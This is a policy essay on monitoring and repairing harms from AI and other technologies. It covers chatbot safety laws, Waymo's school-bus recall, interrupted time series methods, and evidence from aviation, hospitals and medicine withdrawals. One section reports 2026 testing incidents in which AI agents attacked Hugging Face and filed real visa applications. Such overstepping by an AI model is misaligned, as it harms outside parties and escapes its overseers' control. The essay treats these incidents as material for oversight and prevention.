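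The origins of California's law are easier to trace. Its sponsor introduced the bill in January 2025, after Garcia had sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A few individual cases therefore helped to create a source of annual data, which could later show trends that are not visible in individual cases.

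None of these decisions relied on the estimates by Mengesha and colleagues, which were published in 2026. A single well-documented death can persuade a company or legislature to act, but it is a poor guide to who else needs help. Several of the measures protect teenagers, which fits the prominent cases, but parental controls do nothing for suicidal adults.

Existing health regulation has had little influence on the chatbots people use for health. As of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder. Mengesha and colleagues note that people use general-purpose chatbots as health tools by default, partly because healthcare organisations have been cautious about adopting AI.

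### What changed after the agent incidents of 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and filed visa applications were being tested, so the first changes were to testing and internal use. OpenAI blocked the hacking test and moved the research model behind most of the attack into restricted storage.

OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the White House accord in September. Fischer and Presta write that the signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits. These commitments could turn lessons from the incidents into lasting company rules, but they are still mostly promises, since the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 2027.

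Anthropic disclosed the visa applications on 9 October, and a week later NIST, NSA and CISA published ten recommended practices for companies that train and test agents. Among other things, the agencies advise companies to write an after-action report. Anthropic's disclosure probably did not lead to the guidance, because three agencies are unlikely to have written and agreed on ten practices in a week. The July attack is a more plausible influence.

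Incidents can affect a later release decision by giving developers new behaviour to test for. After an agent mistakes a live government form for a practice copy, a developer can check whether its next model makes the same mistake. Hoefer expects incident records to help others too, such as standards bodies that need evidence on which precautions work and insurers that want to know which controls reduce risk.

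A developer also has to judge whether behaviour seen in a research setup would recur with customers. OpenAI found that attacks on outside systems were far rarer in the customer setup. This finding supports releasing a model in that form, but it does not justify less caution about internal use, where the attack took place.

Government institutes can also find a weakness before it causes an incident. In September 2025 Anthropic described how the US and UK institutes had tested several versions of the filters meant to stop people from using its models to make weapons. The tests took place before Anthropic deployed the filters with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One weakness was serious enough that the company redesigned the filters instead of just patching the flaw. That year the US institute also found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day.

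These cases show that government testing can lead to fixes, but both accounts come from companies that took the advice. Because the institutes publish selectively, outsiders can't tell how often a company released a model despite a warning.

### Where the chain breaks

Many findings never lead to a fix because nobody is responsible for carrying it out. Waymo was clearly responsible for fixing its school-bus problem, since it writes the software, owns the cars and has a legal duty to recall defective vehicles. Responsibility is less clear when one company builds a model and another sells a product based on it. In the pharmacy case, each company could reasonably expect the other to warn the remaining customers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers' contracts with business customers specify in advance which restrictions the developer may impose.

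Assigning roles is not enough. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute published OpenAI's description of its incident plans, which included escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. In June 2026, on-call staff still advised that the hacking test could continue after an alarm.

A fix can also go unchecked once a company has declared it complete. Waymo's recall looked fully successful because every affected car had the new software, but the district cared about whether the cars stayed stopped. Austin reported new violations in January, yet NHTSA didn't open its query until almost 11 months after the recall. A check agreed in advance, for example after three months of school days, could have revealed the problem much sooner.

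Lessons often stay inside the company that learned them. AI developers share some information voluntarily, but they can leave out whatever is embarrassing. Competition also discourages openness, because a company that withdraws a risky model may lose customers to a rival that still sells a similar one. Public recall filings avoid much of this problem. For example, any maker of self-driving cars can read in Waymo's filing how its attempt to keep its cars out of the way of buses made them pass the buses, and can check its own software for the same conflict.

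That conflict also shows how fixing one harm can cause another. Waymo had a good reason to stop its cars from blocking priority vehicles, since one obstructed an ambulance in Austin in March 2026. But a car that clears the road too readily may drive past children getting off a bus. Making it always wait may delay an ambulance, so engineers have to test both situations after every change.

Harm can also move between products. A teenager who can no longer talk freely to a Character.AI persona may turn to a general-purpose chatbot, or to a model running on a home computer. Character.AI's records would then show an improvement even if the teenager was no safer. To find out whether teenagers were safer, someone would need to survey them across all the services they use, and also survey those who stopped using chatbots.

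### Required repair plans and their costs

GovAI wants the law to require repair plans. To be useful, each plan would have to name the failure, the change, the person responsible, a deadline, and a measure of success other than whether the change was installed. Waymo, for example, could have used the number of violations per thousand encounters with stopped school buses.

The paperwork would probably take little staff time. NHTSA estimates that complying with its crash-reporting order takes companies 19,208 hours a year in total, the work of about ten full-time employees. Repair plans would take longer per incident, but there are few frontier developers. If ten of them each wrote 20 plans a year, at 150 hours per plan, the total would be 30,000 hours, the work of about 16 full-time employees across the industry.

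The regulator's share would be harder to provide. Spending 40 hours on each of those 200 plans would occupy about four people, more than a tenth of the evaluation staff the EU's AI Office had when enforcement began. The regulator would also need access to the repaired system and people skilled enough to test it, because reading a plan doesn't show that the repair works.

This process would have drawbacks besides the hours it takes. A company might delay an urgent repair if it had to wait for approval, so it should be free to act first and file the plan afterwards, as Waymo did. Its lawyers might resist a frank plan, because the company would be admitting that something failed. Companies might promise whatever is easiest to complete, such as a training course. Sharing a lesson too early could expose other developers with the same weakness, so the regulator might have to warn them privately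 first.

A fixed plan can also commit a company to the wrong repair. Waymo's software update addressed the cause its engineers had found, but the January case pointed to the remote assistants as a cause. The law should therefore let companies revise a plan when new evidence arrives, as long as they explain the change.

The total amount of work depends mostly on which events require a plan. Requiring plans only for incidents that harmed someone would keep the number small, but it would have excluded the alarm of 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when a repair could still have prevented the attack.

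## Is there evidence that monitoring reduces harm?

Incident databases, reporting duties and repair plans are worth the money and staff time they require only if they prevent harm. Aviation, hospitals and drug regulators have decades of experience with them. Their records contain many examples of reports that led to useful fixes but much less evidence that reporting systems reduced total harm, and the evidence on AI is even more limited.

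### Why the question is hard

Better monitoring often raises the number of recorded incidents, even when it reduces the actual number. Suppose a country has 1,000 harmful AI incidents a year and records 10% of them, or 100. A new law raises the share recorded to 40%, and lessons from the extra reports halve the number of incidents. The country now records 40% of 500 incidents, or 200, which is double the earlier count.

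Measures against the same harm are also often introduced at about the same time. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI, Character.AI and California all introduced or announced protections for young chatbot users. If fewer teenagers came to harm that winter, the totals could not show which of these measures caused the decline.

AI products also change so quickly that there is little time to measure any one version. ChatGPT's default model changed in August 2025 and again in October, so a monthly series would have about two data points for the version in between. Late reports make measurement even harder. In the news-based data on self-driving cars that Abraham and colleagues used, incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened.

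### Interrupted time series

The cleanest test would be to introduce monitoring in a randomly chosen half of a group of hospitals or companies and compare the two halves. Governments can rarely introduce a law this way. The main alternative is an interrupted time series, which uses the trend before a change to predict what would have happened without the change.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) demonstrate the method in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, using Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. They had monthly counts of hospital admissions for acute heart problems for 36 months before the ban and 23 months after. Admissions after the ban were about 11% lower than expected from the earlier pattern.

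The equation, in the form that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) gave in a correction to their tutorial, is:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

- Y is the number of events in a month, and T is the number of the month.
- T₀ is the month when the change begins. X is 0 before that month and 1 from then on.
- β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the monthly rise or fall before the change.
- β₂ is the sudden jump or drop when the change begins, and β₃ is the change in the slope afterwards.

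Take an invented bank whose chatbot answers questions about fees. Customers can press a button to report a wrong answer. They send 104 reports in the first month, and the number grows by 4 a month as more people use the chatbot. In month 13 the bank installs a fix. Reports drop to 76 and then grow by only 2 a month:

Y = 100 + 4T − 76X − 2(T − 13)X

If the old trend had continued, the bank would have received 152 reports in month 13 and 196 in month 24. It received half as many, 76 and 98, so the fix seems to have halved the mistakes.

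Then an auditor reads 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from month 12 and 5,000 from month 13, and finds 100 wrong answers in each batch. The chatbot is as unreliable as before. At that rate, it made about 304 mistakes in month 13's 15,200 conversations. The update containing the fix also moved the report button from below each answer into a menu. The equation describes the reports perfectly, but they fell because customers went from reporting half of all mistakes to reporting a quarter.

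(The correction to the tutorial matters here. The original equation had T in place of T − T₀ in the last term. With the bank's figures, β₂ would then be −50, and a reader could easily take that for the size of the drop, which was 76.)

Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn about changes in recording that coincide with the measure being studied, and describe several ways to detect other events that could affect the results. One is to track an outcome that the measure shouldn't affect. If the bank's customers also sent half as many reports about slow loading, that would suggest that moving the button had reduced reporting. Another is to use a comparison group, such as a second bank that moved its button in the same month but did not install the fix.

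Staggering the introduction of a fix also helps. If the bank had installed its fix in one country in March, another in June and a third in September, and reports had fallen each time, the falls would probably not have been a coincidence. But staggering would not have exposed the bank's error if the bank had also moved the button in each country when it installed the fix. Researchers can also withdraw a measure and see whether the problem returns, though nobody should do this with a fix for dangerous advice. Whatever the design, researchers should decide what kind of effect to expect before they look at the results, because random variation will fit some pattern.

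### Aviation

The long decline in aviation accidents can't show how much reporting systems contributed, although they often get much of the credit. They developed alongside better engines, cockpit collision warnings and improved training.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, get closer to an answer with data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Their statistical model accounts for lasting differences between airlines, so a generally safe airline doesn't distort the result. Airlines improved after accidents, their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. This is good evidence that airlines learn from such events, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a reporting system, because an airline would hear about a crash without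 one.

A 1974 plane crash suggests how sharing reports could help. TWA flight 514 hit the ground outside Dulles airport, near Washington, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, according to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, a United Airlines flight had narrowly escaped an accident with the same cause. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry.

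Half a century later, the industry had far more data, but this did not prevent another crash outside Washington. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that investigators found thousands of earlier occasions on which helicopters and commercial aircraft had come unsafely close near the airport. After a near miss in 2013, in which an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter (Eno Center for Transportation, *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*), a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not follow the advice, and closed part of the route only after the crash.

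The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the midair collision over the Potomac River included the FAA's failure to review the available data regularly and to act on recommendations (NTSB). The board also criticised the Army for having no programme to monitor the flight data of its helicopters near major airports (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*). It made 50 recommendations of its own, some of which were still open six months later. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy*, Homendy (2026) insisted that all of them were necessary to prevent another such accident.

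The danger in 2013 was very obvious, so evidently not every regulator learns from obvious near misses as the airlines tend to.

### Hospitals

Hospitals adopted incident reporting partly because of aviation's reputation, but research on its effects is discouraging. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies. It found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change their procedures, for example by relabelling syringes or requiring two people to check a drug, but little evidence that patients fared better as a result.

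Some of the positive results have the same weakness as the bank's. A secure hospital in Wales used reports to identify when violence and self-harm peaked, then adjusted its staffing and treatment. Reported incidents fell over two years, but because reports were also the measure of success, staff may simply have reported less. In another study, fewer falls ended in fractures after staff began assessing each patient's risk of falling. This result is easier to believe because a broken bone is hard to overlook, but the study did not show whether the improvement lasted.

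HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the inspector general of the US health department, traces where the process breaks down. The inspectors had used patients' records to identify harm in October 2018, and asked hospitals what they had done about it. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the numbers:

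| Stage | Harm events |
|---|---|
| In the survey | 266 |
| Captured by a hospital's own systems | 94 |
| Captured, with enough information to follow up | 48 |
| Investigated, out of those 48 | 17 |
| Followed by an improvement, out of those 17 | 11 |

If the 48 events were typical of all captured events, only about one harm event in twelve led to an improvement. Of the 17 events that hospitals investigated, 11 led to a change, but investigating the other 31 might not have led to changes as often. Hospitals often skipped an investigation because they considered the harm unavoidable or already knew the cause, and they were probably right in some cases. In HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, doctors who reviewed the records judged only 43% of harm events preventable.

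Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five of those 15.

Over the longer term, hospitals seem to have become better at recording harm without reducing it much. An earlier inspection, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that reporting systems captured 14% of harm events, compared with at least 35% in the later one. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the later inspection also counted other surveillance systems. The share of Medicare patients harmed in hospital was 27% in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018, but the later figure comes from a sample of 770 patients and could be off by about three points either way by chance. Nobody knows how much harm there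 would have been if hospitals had recorded less.

Researchers give several explanations for the poor results. Hospitals define incidents narrowly or inconsistently, and doctors may fear lawsuits or see reporting as a way for managers to control them. Many reports also lead to no action. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3% of processed reports included written advice on how to prevent a recurrence.

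### Medicines

The link between reports and action is clearer for medicines, because a regulator can take a dangerous one off the market. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) reviewed 462 medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions. In 72% of cases, the supporting evidence was anecdotal reports, which doctors and patients send in without a formal study. The median delay between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over the decades.

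Withdrawing a medicine ends the harm it does, but whether patients are better off also depends on what they take instead, which a count of withdrawals doesn't measure. Withdrawals are still probably the best evidence that imperfect, voluntary reports can lead to the removal of a hazard, provided someone has the authority to act on them.

### What exists for AI

Studies of what happens after AI incidents have mostly examined how people respond, and have not measured whether harm falls. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged 163 news items and statements, spread over 48 incidents, as responses. Only five were official, proactive responses from a developer or deployer. In these, the companies promised to learn and improve, but did not specify what they had learned or would do differently.

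The findings of Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, are compatible with this, even though they used a language model to search 9,705 entries from three databases and classified responses in 6,893 of them (71%). They counted responses by anyone, including courts, regulators and police, and they counted lawsuits, promises and denials as well as repairs. They also read only one article per entry, usually an early one, so they would have missed many later fixes. They state that they did not check whether anyone carried out the reported actions or whether these reduced harm.

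Public data do not yet allow a useful before-and-after test of the new reporting laws for frontier developers. California has not yet published a summary of its reports, and there is no comparable count from before the law. New York and Illinois could not serve as comparison groups for California in 2026, even though their laws start a year later, because the same few companies sell the same models in all three states.

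The data on self-driving cars come closest to what is needed, because crash reports are compulsory and some mileage figures are available. The cars' crash rate appears to have fallen, but it is hard to tell whether the federal reporting order contributed, because it applied to the whole country at once and the companies were improving their software anyway. The recalls are evidence that a report can lead to a particular fix, but they are weaker evidence that the order made the cars safer overall.

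Adverse-event reports on AI medical devices can expose a faulty device, but on their own they can't show whether these devices are becoming safer.

### The case against reporting

A sceptic could conclude from hospitals' experience that reporting is mostly paperwork. England's national system received 612,414 reports in six months, according to Stavropoulou and colleagues. They also cite an estimate that reporting in the UK's health service used the equivalent of 1,184 employees doing nothing but filling in forms, time that could have gone to treating patients.

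Reporting can also create bad incentives. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) notes that English regulators use incident reports to assess hospitals. A manager can therefore improve a hospital's record by discouraging reports, which is easier than preventing incidents such as falls. People may then see the low numbers and feel reassured when they should be worried.

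Small firms bear a heavier burden because part of the cost is fixed. If a reporting system takes one full-time employee to run, that employee is 10% of the staff at a company of ten but 0.02% at a company of 5,000. This is a weak objection to the American state laws, which cover only frontier developers, but a serious one to proposals that would cover everyone who builds products on a model.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that it works when someone has to act on the findings, and the cases mostly fit this. Regulators can withdraw a medicine, and Waymo had a legal duty to recall its faulty cars, whereas a hospital can usually file a report and do nothing more. Near Washington, despite the reports and the recommendation, the FAA was free to reject the recommendation.

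Defenders of monitoring can use this reply to explain away any failure, because whenever harm doesn't fall, they can say that somebody failed to act. A fair test would specify in advance who must act and by when, and then compare organisations that have such a duty with similar ones that don't. The hospital studies offer little support for collecting reports alone, as the sceptics say. But few of the studies tested reporting with a duty to act, so the sceptics have not shown that this fails too.

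### What the better systems have in common

Several features recur in the systems that seem to work, but the evidence for them varies a lot:

| Feature | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on what to report | In 46% of the cases US hospitals missed, staff did not consider the event to be harm | Good evidence that unclear rules lose reports; little on whether clear ones reduce harm |
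| More than one source of information | Staff reports and reviews of patients' records each found events that the other missed | Good for finding harm; largely untested for preventing it |
| Control by the people who do the work | Dutch surgeons who discussed their own reports every week caught serious events that a records review missed | Weak; a few small studies |
| Attention to how badly a near miss could have ended | Madsen and colleagues found that airlines improved only after near misses with obvious danger | Moderate; many years of data, but one industry and no experiment |
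| Someone with the power and duty to act | Medicine withdrawals, car recalls and the Washington collision | Consistent, but based on cases rather than controlled comparisons |

Control by the people who do the work is the hardest of these to transfer to AI. Surgeons have professional reasons to review their own cases honestly, but an AI company that reviews its own incidents also has a product to sell, so its reviews would need an outside check.

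A regulator could test at modest cost whether enforcing the duty to act on reported faults keeps them from recurring. Suppose 200 businesses report faults in their customer chatbots. The regulator requires them all to make repairs, and randomly chooses 100 to prove after three months that the repair worked. A year later, it tests every chatbot for the original fault. If the fault is back in 30 of the unchecked chatbots and only 10 of the checked ones, the checks very probably prevented some recurrences. Because the regulator runs the same test on every chatbot, businesses could not improve the result by reporting fewer faults.
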